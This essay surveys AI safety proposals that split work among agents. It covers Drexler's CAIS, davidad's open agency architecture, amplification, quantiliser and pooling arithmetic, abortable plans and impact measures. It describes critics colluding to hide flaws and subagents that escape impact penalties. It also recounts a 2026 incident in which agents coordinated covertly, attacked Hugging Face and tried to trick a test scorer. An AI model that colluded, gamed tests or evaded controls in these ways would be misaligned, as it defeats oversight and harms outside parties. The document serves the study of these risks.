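The proposers think three years ahead, but their task is to write a plan, and that task ends the same afternoon whether or not anyone builds the factory. A proposer that cares only about this task gains nothing by protecting the project from its operators. A machine that pours the foundations of one hall can also finish its job even if the factory never opens. The three-year goal belongs to the people who wrote the brief, who pursue it by approving one step at a time and revising the plan when the monitors report a problem. Drexler wants the steps to be small enough that the project can survive an occasional bad proposal or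 mistaken report.

Stopping a builder halfway leaves a half-poured foundation, so the arrangement makes shutdown easy but does not provide an abort.

Much depends on how developers train the proposers. If they reward a proposer whenever the company picks its plan, it will learn to write attractive plans. Drexler would instead optimise plans for how well they would work if the company adopted them, and have the system offer several options with the costs, benefits and risks of each. He concedes that competition may still favour systems that tell people what they like to hear.

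### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler calls the whole collection Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each service performs a type of task, such as translating text or designing circuits, and some services develop new services. The collection can be general even if no single service is, because the development services can build whatever is missing. AI technology can also improve quickly without any agent that rewrites itself. For example, one system finds better training methods, another uses them to make design tools, and a third designs factories with those tools. None of them has the task of improving itself or bringing about a particular state of the world.

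An agent with a narrow task may still have broad knowledge. A good translation program needs some knowledge of history, sport and chemistry, but it only translates. Drexler expects such programs to do only their tasks because training selects for efficiency, and any other activity would waste resources. This argument is persuasive for behaviours that use resources during training. But a tendency that stays inactive until some rare event uses almost none, and the theorem by Cohen and colleagues about imitators relies on that kind of tendency.

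Soares has warned that an AI with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that developers are unlikely to treat medical research as one task for one system. Different systems would model cells, develop laboratory techniques and compare funding proposals, while doctors, patients, regulators and legislatures would keep their present roles. Human oversight would be part of the work, as the law often already requires.

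Oversight doesn't guarantee good results, since a service can give people what they think they want and still harm them, as junk food does. *Book Review* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a related worry that AI services may be better at measurable goals, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving a website's visitors something of real value. The factory's planners might get excellent forecasts of output but poor forecasts of the plant's effects on the town, even if every agent stayed within its limits.

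Drexler later adapted his proposal to large language models, since one such model can fill every role in what he calls a role architecture. In one version, open agency, AI systems propose and evaluate plans, and people choose among them. The proposer and the critic may be the same model with different instructions, and the model starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. The surrounding software then separates the roles, and one programmer can write a short script that links many calls to the model into something that acts like a single persistent agent. Drexler also acknowledges that language models can act like the power-seeking AIs in stories they were trained on.

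A shared library of designs weakens the separation further, because one proposer can leave information there for a later one. Drexler would keep stored information in a form that people can interpret and trace to its source, though he expects this may reduce performance somewhat.

### davidad's Open Agency Architecture

The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) wanted formal guarantees as well. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) separates three activities: modelling the world and recording what people want from it, planning within that model, and acting in real time.

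For the factory, modelling agents would write a formal description of the site, the machinery and the nearby river, and people would review it as programmers review code. Other agents would help people express their wishes in the language of the model, for example as a limit on what enters the river. A planner would then search for a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and a checking program would have to establish that the policy respects the limits. Where the facts are uncertain, the model would contain a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the check would cover the worst of them. AI systems could give the checker hints, which could affect how long the check takes but not whether its result is correct. Finally, representatives of the people affected would decide together whether to deploy the policy.

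In davidad's plan, most of the human judgement therefore comes before deployment, whereas Drexler's choosers step in throughout the project. The top-level policy hands out narrow tasks to agents with very short horizons. A robot that lays pipes might run for a few minutes, but the top-level policy that sets its reward function may run for decades. The robot's short horizon therefore does little to limit the whole system, and safety depends mainly on the check of the top-level policy.

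davidad thought that if any of his assumptions failed, people would notice before deployment, and the attempt would be a flop and not a catastrophe. A reader who summarised part of the plan in a comment on davidad's post raised the obvious difficulty that finding such a policy is essentially the task of building and aligning a general AI. Whatever searches for the policy will also exploit any weakness in the theorem. In March 2024 davidad noted that Safeguarded AI, his programme at the British research funding agency ARIA, had largely made the draft obsolete. He regards Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture too, but no longer uses the phrase as a proper name.

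Soares argues that in any division into services, either the services are too weak to matter or one of them has enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem. davidad accepts that his planner is such a component, and relies on the formal checks to keep it on target. Drexler answers that he never assumed weak components, and argues that even very capable ones can be prevented from colluding.

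### Whether capable agents would collude

The critics in the factory example are useful only if they report what they find. Suppose a proposer hides a flaw in the control software that would later let AI agents take over the plant. Every critic notices, but keeps quiet because it expects to benefit. According to Drexler, many researchers simply assume that highly capable systems would cooperate in this way, when in fact it depends on the circumstances:

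| Collusion is easier when | Designers can instead |
|---|---|
| only a few agents have to agree | use many proposers and critics |
| it works even if some agents refuse | let one critic's report block a plan |
| the agents have similar histories and goals | train them differently and reward critics for finding faults |
| the agents can communicate freely | allow only the messages that each task needs |
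| the agents meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | use fixed models that make a single decision and keep no memory of it |
| the agents all know about these circumstances | give each agent only the information for its task |

Drexler thinks these measures are practical because developers have other reasons to adopt most of them. For example, several proposers produce better options, and varied critics catch more unintentional mistakes. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he restates the argument and applies it to even the most self-interested systems. He claims only that *some* arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of a system that would collude doesn't refute the claim.

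Much of the protection comes from diversity. Suppose each of ten critics has a 0.3 probability of reporting the hidden flaw. All ten stay silent only 2.8% of the time if they decide independently, but 70% of the time if they are copies that always decide alike. This is a problem for role architectures, where one model may play every part. Drexler accepts that for some purposes designers must treat several copies as a single source of information.

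Yudkowsky objects that if twenty agents much smarter than their designers would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, it is hubris to expect the designers to make them betray one another. Even agents with different goals can all benefit from ending human control and dividing the gains, unless their goals are exact opposites. Each agent can cooperate on condition that it predicts the others will, but people can't join the bargain because they can't predict the agents well enough. When someone suggested deliberately giving critics opposite goals, Yudkowsky replied that this would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods provide.

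Drexler's argument depends on designers keeping the channels between agents narrow, at least one critic preferring to report, and somebody understanding the report and acting on it. He adds that a superintelligent agent could infer that collusion is risky because some of the other agents are rivals or judges. Yudkowsky's argument depends on agents having goals beyond their current task and being able to predict one another despite the barriers. davidad finds Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups, but agrees with Yudkowsky that collusion between two agents that interact without constraints probably becomes nearly certain as they grow more capable. On either view, a developer who hurriedly builds a system from copies of one model gets little of the protection that Drexler describes.

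### Amplification

Christiano's proposal, called amplification, divides up the thinking. It starts with a person H and a simple AI assistant A₀. To decide where the factory should go, the person splits the question into smaller ones about flood risk, road access and labour costs, gives each to a copy of the assistant, and combines the answers. Together they form a more capable but slower system, Amplify(H, A₀). Developers then train a new assistant to do what this system does, only faster, and repeat the process:

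Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

If the person consults ten copies each time, the assistant after six rounds approximates a system with a million copies of the first one.

Each assistant receives only its own question and the answers to any questions it asks. In the version that Yudkowsky criticised, it imitates a person who works for at most one day, because developers couldn't collect enough examples of people working for a month. The person at the top can stop asking questions at any time. However, the task is divided mainly during training, which produces a single model, and nobody can halt an individual step of that model's reasoning.

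Christiano hopes that each round preserves alignment. A team of earlier assistants oversees the new assistant, and the team should be more capable than the new assistant and able to spot its mistakes.

### Parts that do not understand the whole

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) objects that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. It adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules to answer questions well in Chinese. The whole room might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, but then his own tastes can't affect what the room orders from a restaurant. In the same way, thousands of kind people could each carry out one operation of a computer program without knowing that the program is malicious or when to stop it.

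As a test case, Yudkowsky imagined agents that know only arithmetic at first, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop for good. He asked whether a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. No everyday metaphor explains the method well enough for an engineer to use it. Yudkowsky suspected that the agents would either fail or blindly carry out the steps of a larger intelligence. In the second case, their good intentions would have no influence on what that intelligence did.

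Christiano, replying within Yudkowsky's text, agreed that aligned parts are not enough, but argued that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures and doesn't simply appear. He would start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds ability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether people can break difficult thinking into small parts without harmful optimisation, and proposed settling that by experiment.

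They also disagreed about the standard that guides each round. Christiano compared amplification to AlphaGo, in which a search improves on a network's moves and the network then learns to imitate the search. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who wins. Amplification has no such outside standard, so it works only if the people it imitates would reach good answers given unlimited time. Christiano accepted this condition and thinks those people would meet it.

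Side effects are another difficulty. A test can show that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. Control software for a factory raises the same problem. Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid it, but he thought that imitating a person exactly takes more ability than the person has. Humans are much smarter than pocket calculators, for example, but can't imitate one without pen and paper. Christiano doesn't rely on exact imitation. He hopes that a smarter overseer with some insight into the assistant's reasoning can detect harmful side effects, and that other methods can find the situations in which the assistant is most likely to fail. He called both of these hard problems.

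In the discussion below the essay, a reader thought 100,000 scientists who each work for a week, one after another, could plausibly match one scientist who works for a year. The reader did not believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one with a week, unless they became "human transistors". Ten minutes is too short to absorb what earlier scientists found and add to it. Christiano replied that a group can hold knowledge that no member holds. Two people might each keep track of a different constraint on a theory, while others work with both. A search through many candidate ideas could stand in for a creative leap. But the search might find an idea that merely fools whoever evaluates it, so people would also need a safe way to divide the evaluation.

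Another reader doubted that the agents' good intentions matter at all. If the agents faithfully carry out their instructions, everything depends on the procedure that combines their work, and getting that right may be as hard as the original alignment problem. This objection is hard to answer, and Christiano partly concedes it, since his stated goal also relies on how the agents are combined.

Christiano expected good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, he described progress as reasonable but much slower than he had hoped, even though the test problems were easier than inventing Hessian-free optimisation.

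### Whether only the top agent matters

Ordinary companies also do things that no employee could do alone, and most are only moderately misaligned. One participant in the amplification debate attributed this to executives who roughly understand the whole company, and to small teams that lack the power to do much damage. Perhaps, then, aligning whoever is at the top is enough.

A critic raised this with Jan Kulveit, who wants a mathematical theory of hierarchical agency, in which agents combine into larger agents. Kulveit replied that the larger agent need not be the more powerful one. A university's tea appreciation society has some agency, but far less than any of its members. Someone who knows that the society means well still knows very little about what its members will do.

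The critic's point is strongest for davidad's architecture, where the top-level policy sets the goals of the agents below it. It is weaker for the factory, where the people at the top depend on reports from proposers and critics. Even with excellent intentions and full authority to stop the work, those people may approve a dangerous plan because every report they received was misleading.

Kulveit and the critic also disagreed about what the first general AIs will look like. Kulveit expects that researchers will be able to describe them as composites, much as they can describe a single human mind. The critic thinks this is a poor description of the mind, and that the components of such AIs won't behave much like agents. If the critic is right, a theory of subagents would explain little about an AI produced by ordinary training, though it would still apply where designers deliberately make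 the parts into agents.

### Competition from unified agents

A system with critics, handovers and human choosers takes extra time and money, and a rival could give the whole factory project to one agent. If the unified agent is faster, careful developers may lose customers or abandon precautions. One participant in the collusion debate guessed that finding a capable divided system first would take a hundred times the resources going into unified systems. Christiano, who hopes to keep this overhead low, thinks even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a proposal.

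Drexler thinks dividing a task adds less overhead than it seems to. A unified agent would have to perform the same subtasks, but out of sight, and an extra check by an AI critic uses computing time rather than paid staff. He concedes that the need for speed will push people to hand tactical decisions to AI, as in missile defence and high-speed trading. Strategic decisions leave more time, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. People can also choose a strategy slowly and still respond fast in an emergency if they approve the response in advance.

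Many decisions in running a factory fall between missile defence and grand strategy in how quickly they must be made. Drexler suggests that in urgent cases a manager could glance at a menu of good options and pick one on instinct. That keeps the manager formally in charge, but a manager who does it fifty times a day has little chance of noticing a bad plan.

Yudkowsky asks what people would do with limited systems if someone else could build a far stronger agent six months later. Drexler would first use the systems to design defences and test them against simulated attacks, so that the defenders control most of the physical resources before such an agent appears. But he acknowledges that a collection of services able to develop any new service could also build a dangerous unified agent for someone who asked, unless its operators prevented it.

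## Whether limited parts make a limited whole

Dividing a task among agents keeps the whole system correctable only if the limits on each agent still hold when the agents work together. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2025) showed that people can combine individually safe models to unsafe ends, so testing each model alone is not enough. For quantilisers, simple arithmetic shows how much protection remains when agents are combined. The calculations below use invented numbers for illustration. They start from the single-agent bound, which says that a 10% quantiliser is at most ten times as likely to take any given action as an agent sampling from its base distribution.

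### Harms that need several agents

Suppose three agents choose the settings for a pressure tank in the heat-pump factory. One sets the working pressure, another the point at which the relief valve opens, and the third the level at which the alarm sounds. Each has one dangerous option, and the tank bursts only if all three choose theirs. Human engineers, whose habits supply the base distribution, choose each dangerous option 1% of the time, independently. The dangerous options also make the tank slightly more productive, so each agent ranks its own among its best 10%.

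A 10% quantiliser then picks its dangerous option 10% of the time. With the engineers, the chance of a burst is 0.01³, or one in a million. With the agents, it is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Every agent has stayed within its tenfold limit, but a burst has become a thousand times more likely. If the team chooses new settings every day, the average wait for a burst falls from about 2,700 years to less than three.

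The general result follows from multiplying the single-agent bounds. If *k* agents choose independently, and each quantilises at *q*, then

Q₁(*a*₁) × … × Q*ₖ*(*aₖ*) ≤ (1/*q*)^*k* × γ₁(*a*₁) × … × γ*ₖ*(*aₖ*).

A harm that depends on the joint choice can therefore be up to (1/*q*)^*k* times as likely as under the joint base distribution, and the tank example reaches this limit.

When the harm each agent causes doesn't depend on what the others do, the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. If each dangerous setting caused its own small leak, the engineers would cause an average of 0.03 leaks a day and the agents 0.3.

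| Type of harm | Engineers | Three 10% quantilisers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst, which needs all three dangerous settings | 0.0001% chance a day | 0.1% chance a day | 1,000 times |
| Leaks, one for each dangerous setting | 0.03 a day | 0.3 a day | 10 times |

Each of the three agents would have to choose from the best 46% of its actions to keep the joint increase to tenfold. With ten agents, each would have to choose from the best 79%, so it would do very little selecting.

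The thousandfold increase is a worst case, because it occurs only if every agent ranks its part of the harm highly. If the alarm agent's dangerous option falls outside its best 10%, that agent never picks it and the tank never bursts. But designers can't check this for a harm they have forgotten to consider.

The same multiplication applies when one agent makes *k* decisions in a row and quantilises each separately. This probably contributed to the poor behaviour in repeated games that MIRI reported. One remedy is to quantilise once over the whole sequence. In his game experiments, Carey treated an agent's policy for an entire game as a single action, which brings the factor back to 1/*q*. A team could do the same by drawing complete sets of settings from the engineers' joint behaviour and picking one from the best 10%. That needs a central process that can generate and score plans for the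 whole team, so the designers lose some of the separation they wanted from dividing the task.

### Agents that share a model

The bound assumes independent choices, and agents that run on the same underlying model may not choose independently. In the extreme case, three copies choose their dangerous settings together or not at all. Each copy still chooses its dangerous setting only 10% of the time, but the tank also bursts 10% of the time, which is 100,000 times as often as with the engineers. The limit of 1,000 no longer applies because multiplying the three probabilities no longer gives the chance of a burst.

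Designers can give each copy its own random draws, but the copies will still rank actions the same way. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of wrongly ranking the dangerous settings highly. The chance that all the agents inherit this mistake is one in a thousand if they run on three models with independent errors, but one in ten if they all run on one model. The copied critics in the previous section had the same weakness.

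Independence can be dangerous when the base distribution comes from people who coordinate. Suppose two drivers wait at opposite ends of a narrow bridge. Each goes first half the time, and they never go together because each watches the other. If two agents replace them, each imitating one driver's overall habits without watching the other end, both will set off together a quarter of the time. Neither agent has selected for anything, so *q* is 1 for both, yet they cause collisions that the drivers never did. The bound compares the agents with people who act independently, but real teams are often safe because their members coordinate.

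### A coordinator that undoes the limits

A system may also need something to choose among the agents' proposals. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, a 10% quantiliser picked the catastrophic plan 1% of the time. Suppose that 100 such quantilisers each propose a plan, and a coordinator adopts the one with the highest score. The catastrophic plan outscores all the others, so the coordinator adopts it if even one agent proposes it. The probability of that is

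1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If the coordinator draws one of the proposals at random instead, the probability stays at 1%. The coordinator could also compromise by drawing at random from the ten highest-scoring proposals.

| Coordinator's rule | Chance of the catastrophic plan | Average value when it adopts a harmless plan |
|---|---|---|
| Draw any proposal at random | 1% | 0.95 |
| Draw from the best ten | about 10% | 0.995 |
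| Take the best | about 63% | 0.999 |

The compromise has about the same risk as a single 1% quantiliser, because its two layers of 10% selection multiply to 1%. Taking the best proposal is much worse. It gains less than 0.05 in value over a random draw and makes the catastrophe 63 times more likely.

The calculation assumes that the agents propose plans independently, that a catastrophic plan always scores highest, and that the coordinator can't recognise one. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If the agents are copies that all make the same proposal, the risk is only 1% under any of the rules, though the coordinator gains nothing from 100 identical proposals. Copies were more dangerous in the tank example because the harm needed every agent, but here one bad proposal is enough, so variety adds risk. If critics independently strike out nine in ten catastrophic plans before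 the ranking, the risk of taking the top-ranked plan falls to about 9.5%.

There is some evidence that repeated attempts by real models follow this arithmetic. When attempts are independent, the logarithm of the chance that they all fail falls linearly with the number of attempts. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found a nearly linear relationship when AI models repeatedly attempted a programming problem. Those models were searching for a correct answer, but the same calculation applies if each attempt has a small, independent chance of producing a catastrophic plan.

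A person who always adopts the best-looking plan is also a coordinator, as is the person in amplification who consults many copies of an assistant and keeps the best-looking answer. Drexler's advice to use many proposers can therefore increase risk. In the example, going from 10 proposers to 100 raises the risk from about 10% to 63% if the chooser takes the highest score. The safety of his arrangement thus depends much more on the critics and choosers than on how weakly each proposer searches.

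### What theorems about pooling show

A coordinator picks one agent's proposal, but agents can also merge into a single agent that reflects all of them. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, developed a theory of when the members gain from such a merger. They represent an agent as a probability distribution P over a finite set of outcomes and give each outcome *o* the utility log P(*o*), so an agent prefers the outcomes that it makes likely. They consider two ways of combining agents, with weights that add up to 1:

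- *Linear pooling* takes the weighted average of the agents' probabilities.
- *Logarithmic pooling* raises each agent's probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 1.

They concentrate on logarithmic pooling because neural networks produce scores that correspond to log-probabilities, and adding such scores pools the distributions logarithmically. A member benefits from a pool if its expected utility is higher under the pool's distribution than under its own.

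Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling can't do this either for two agents with different distributions when there are only two possible outcomes. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can make every member of some groups strictly better off, but for other groups no choice of positive weights does so.

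For example, suppose two agents both give outcome A a probability of 90%, but one gives B 8% and C 2%, while the other gives B 2% and C 8%. With equal weights, their logarithmic pool gives A about 91.8% and B and C about 4.1% each. Each agent's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because the pool makes the outcome they both like more likely. By contrast, the linear pool gives 90%, 5% and 5%, and each agent's expected utility falls to −0.417.

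These theorems are about the members' own welfare, and a pool that suits its members can still be dangerous to others. The two pooling rules differ in whether they preserve a limit on harm. Suppose one agent gives A 98%, B 1% and a disaster 1%, while the other gives A 1%, B 98% and the disaster 1%. The linear pool gives the disaster 1%, and it never gives an outcome a higher probability than the highest any member gives it. The logarithmic pool gives the disaster 4.8%, because each agent nearly rules out the other's favourite, which leaves the disaster with a larger share of the total.

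Linear pooling amounts to picking a member at random and letting it decide, as the random coordinator did with the 100 proposals. It preserves a limit on harm that every member shares, but Lee and colleagues consider it an unstable way to combine agents, because a member with opposed preferences can badly hurt the rest if picked. Logarithmic pooling can suit every member but doesn't preserve the limit. Designers who care about the limit therefore have a reason to prefer linear pooling, even though they would be choosing the less stable rule by Lee and colleagues' account.

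The paper also shows that any agent that gives every outcome some probability is the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct subagents greater than one. Designers can fix some of the subagents in advance and still make the pool match any such agent by adding at least two more. Finding several harmless subagents in a system is therefore very weak evidence about the whole if others remain unknown. An agent can also gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses.

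Lee and colleagues also apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model towards a good persona seems to make the opposite persona easier to bring out. They prove that if the model's overall behaviour has to stay close to what it was, giving more weight to the good persona means giving more weight to an opposed one, unless other components that agree with the good persona lose weight. This follows partly from the constraint itself, since something has to offset the change, but it does show that strengthening a good part need not improve the whole when training also limits how much the whole can change. Treating a model's personas as subagents in this sense is an assumption, though, and the theorems don't establish that ordinary training produces such subagents.

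### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents worked together without anyone planning it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, with tens of thousands of agents. Each had its own task and a limited budget, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some instead worked together and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. OpenAI published its own technical report the same month.

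According to METR, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents gave themselves names, set up mailboxes and assigned one another work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

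The message board had much the same effect as the coordinator that takes the best of 100 proposals. When one agent found a promising way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to pursue it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused on ethical grounds, but this made no difference because the attack didn't need every agent.

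The budgets of individual agents didn't limit the group's work either. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which then organised hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but might produce information for the rest. Recruiters looked for volunteers among agents with little budget left. The factory in the previous section relied on agents that care only about their own tasks. The agents here also had separate tasks, but many wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective".

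METR and OpenAI describe the agents' motive somewhat differently. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they believed, apparently wrongly, that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the primary motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, which it describes as an attempt to cheat on the test.

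The two accounts may overlap, since an agent could want the records of earlier attempts for either purpose. METR also warns that its investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the findings about motive.

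About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the agents often understood one another's cryptic messages with very little context, and suggested this may be because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. Two agents also seem to have invented mailboxes separately, within about five hours of each other. This kind of dependence undermines the calculation that assumes independent agents. Most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion were also present, including similar agents, open communication and repeated contact. The incident shows that collusion can happen under those conditions, but it doesn't test his claim that designers can prevent it by changing them.

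The incident is also weak evidence about soft optimisation, because OpenAI hadn't built these agents to optimise softly, and they rarely gave up. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and later found that training had also rewarded some improvised communication and some cheating. It had switched off its product safeguards, and it attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. A softly optimising agent given an impossible task might have reported that it couldn't finish.

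Two of OpenAI's findings suggest that persistence mattered. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that no model had ever solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A cap on effort might therefore have kept many of them off the board. However, agents that ran for longer also had more time to come across it, and OpenAI didn't compare them with agents designed to stop at a good enough answer.

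## Plans that can be aborted midway

A cap on effort can keep agents from starting something harmful, but it does not stop what they have already started. In Yudkowsky's example of an AI that paints a car pink with self-copying nanomachines, shutting down the AI leaves the machines running. In an abortable plan, the AI gives every machine a way to destroy itself on command, and each copy inherits it. The operators can then abort at any moment, and the machines destroy themselves with very little further action by the AI.

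### A condition for abortable plans

Yudkowsky's definition is informal: at any moment, the unfinished plan and the abort together should have minimal impact on the world. The following condition is a reconstruction of that idea, not his own formula. Suppose a plan ends at time *T*. Let *p*ₜ be the part that the system has completed by time *t*, *a*ₜ the abort subplan for that moment, I a measure of impact, and ε the most impact that the operators will accept. The plan is abortable if

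I(*p*ₜ followed by *a*ₜ) ≤ ε for every *t* before *T*.

The condition must hold at every moment because the operators may press the button at any time. A plan can easily meet it at the start and violate it later. Suppose a company wants to replace an old factory hall and accepts an impact of 5 units.

| Last step completed | Impact if the system only shuts down | Impact after an abort |
|---|---|---|
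| Ordered the steel | 20 | 1 |
| Put up scaffolding | 30 | 3 |
| Demolished the old hall | 80 | 75 |

An abort can return the steel and take down the scaffolding, but it can't restore the demolished hall, so the plan isn't abortable. The designers could end the AI's plan just before the demolition, let people decide whether to go ahead, and start a second plan from the empty site. Many useful jobs include an irreversible step, and each such step adds a decision for people to make.

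The abort subplan must also be ready before anyone needs it. If the AI had to devise one after the operators ordered it to abort, they would be relying on a new plan from a system they had just decided to stop. In the car example, the AI can't release a machine until its self-destruct mechanism works.

A system made of abortable parts may still not be abortable. If 1,000 agents each leave 0.1 units of impact, the total is 100 units, far over the company's limit. The aborts can also interfere with one another. Suppose one agent has closed a road and another has put up a temporary bridge to replace it. Reopening the road takes a day and removing the bridge takes an hour. Either abort alone leaves the town with a route, but if both start together, the town has none for 23 hours, so someone has to plan the order of the aborts for the whole system.

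### Measuring what an abort leaves behind

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) looked for a general definition of low impact that would keep even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal from changing the world extensively. The reference entry *low impact* explains why simple definitions fail. Counting the things an action affects gives every action the same score, because every action affects everything slightly. Measuring the size of the changes fails for chaotic systems such as the weather. Any action will alter next year's storms, so deliberately causing a hurricane might add nothing to the score. An AI could also lower its score by controlling the weather, or by altering its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing.

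The entry also describes how hard it is to separate wanted consequences from unwanted ones. For example, people should notice that their cars are pink, but the paint shouldn't go on replicating. An abort makes this easier, since the operators usually no longer want the plan's results. But if an AI has cured half the patients in a hospital when the operators abort, it shouldn't make them ill again. The measure has to exclude the cured patients, which requires a judgement about what matters.

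The choice of baseline also matters. An *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing from the start. A *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The stepwise version works badly for aborts. Once the nanomachines exist, the AI incurs no penalty for doing nothing while they spread, but is penalised for destroying them, because that changes what would otherwise happen. With an inaction baseline, destroying them brings the world closer to what it would have been without the AI's actions.

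An inaction baseline can still mislead when there are several agents. *low impact* credits Armstrong with noticing that if two AIs share a task, and each would take over if the other did nothing, each concludes that its own impact is close to zero. Their combined impact may still be very large. Comparing the world with one in which neither AI acts would avoid this error, but the designers would have to know which agents to include.

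A reader of the entry suggested training the AI to predict which changes people would consider problematic, instead of defining impact by hand. An AI that can recognise big changes could at least flag them as possibly important. Another participant replied that people can check only a limited number of items. Ten checkers who each make 4 detailed and 40 quick checks a day can examine 440 items, so a catastrophe that the AI ranks as the thousandth most worrying would go unchecked.

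### Escaping the measure through a created agent

Armstrong found a more specific problem with impact measures that penalise changes in an agent's own power. One of them, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary goals R₁, R₂ and so on, which the agent isn't supposed to pursue. For an action *a* in state *s*, the penalty is

Σᵢ |Q(Rᵢ, *s*, *a*) − Q(Rᵢ, *s*, ∅)|,

where Q is how well the agent could achieve the goal from then on, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty is meant to stop the agent from becoming much more powerful, whatever it might use the power for.

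In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong puts a robot in a grid world where it earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The auxiliary goal is to press a red button. The robot can also assemble a second robot from nearby parts, and it programs this second robot to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. Building it incurs no penalty, because the first robot can still walk to the red button as quickly as before. From then on the first robot does nothing, which always has zero penalty under the stepwise baseline, while the second robot acts without restriction.

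Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily help. The penalty could compare the states several turns later, assuming the first robot follows some test policy. The created agent can then behave well whenever the first robot follows that policy, and do as it likes otherwise. The trick fails if the test policy is the one the first robot actually follows, and the measure then amounts to an inaction baseline from the moment the created agent exists.

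The inaction baseline leaves a smaller loophole. The first robot starts eight steps from the red button. If it takes the short route to the blue button, it comes within one step of the red one, which increases its power to press the red button and incurs a penalty. The created agent can take the short route while the first robot stays where it is. The created agent still mustn't press the red button, but it incurs no penalty for being able to.

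This works only if the first robot gives up some control. If it could order the created agent to press the red button, that would count as its own power. The penalty therefore favours created agents that refuse some of their creator's orders. They could still accept an order to stop, but the penalty gives the first robot no reason to build them that way.

Penalties for becoming weaker are harder to escape. If the robot gives its only legs to an independent agent it has created, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty for losing that ability.

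One possible fix is to count the created agent's power as well. This requires a way to identify created agents, and Armstrong asks how to distinguish one from a boulder that someone has set rolling. Another possible fix is to directly penalise changes in the world relative to an inaction baseline, whoever causes them. Creating an agent doesn't neutralise that penalty, but the penalty no longer limits power that nobody has used yet.

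A reader proposed dropping the comparison with doing nothing, but noted that the AI would then have an incentive to keep people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. The reader also expected that robust measures would have to include details of the particular environment. Another participant disagreed, saying that simple measures already work in complex environments.

Armstrong thinks the problem extends beyond created agents. Any measure based on what an agent *could* do later gives the agent a reason to restrict its own options. For example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn can walk past the red button without penalty. A measure of actual changes therefore suits an abort better, provided it also covers what the leftover agents will do later.

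### Reaching every worker

Even a perfect measure doesn't help if the abort order fails to arrive. Suppose 1,000 workers double in number every hour, and an abort stops all but 10. Seven hours later there are 10 × 2⁷ = 1,280 workers, more than before the abort. If the order misses only one worker, its descendants pass 1,000 after ten hours. Cutting the number of missed workers from 10 to one therefore gains the operators only about three hours. Sending the order again helps if it missed workers by chance, but a worker that is out of contact will probably miss it again.

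If authorisation expires, the operators don't need to reach every worker to stop the work. Each worker may act only until a set time, which the operators keep extending while they want the work to continue. Copies inherit the expiry time of the worker that made them. If authorisation lasts an hour and the operators renewed it just before the abort, the 10 missed workers can double to 20 before they all stop. If each copy got a fresh hour instead, the workers could continue indefinitely by copying themselves.

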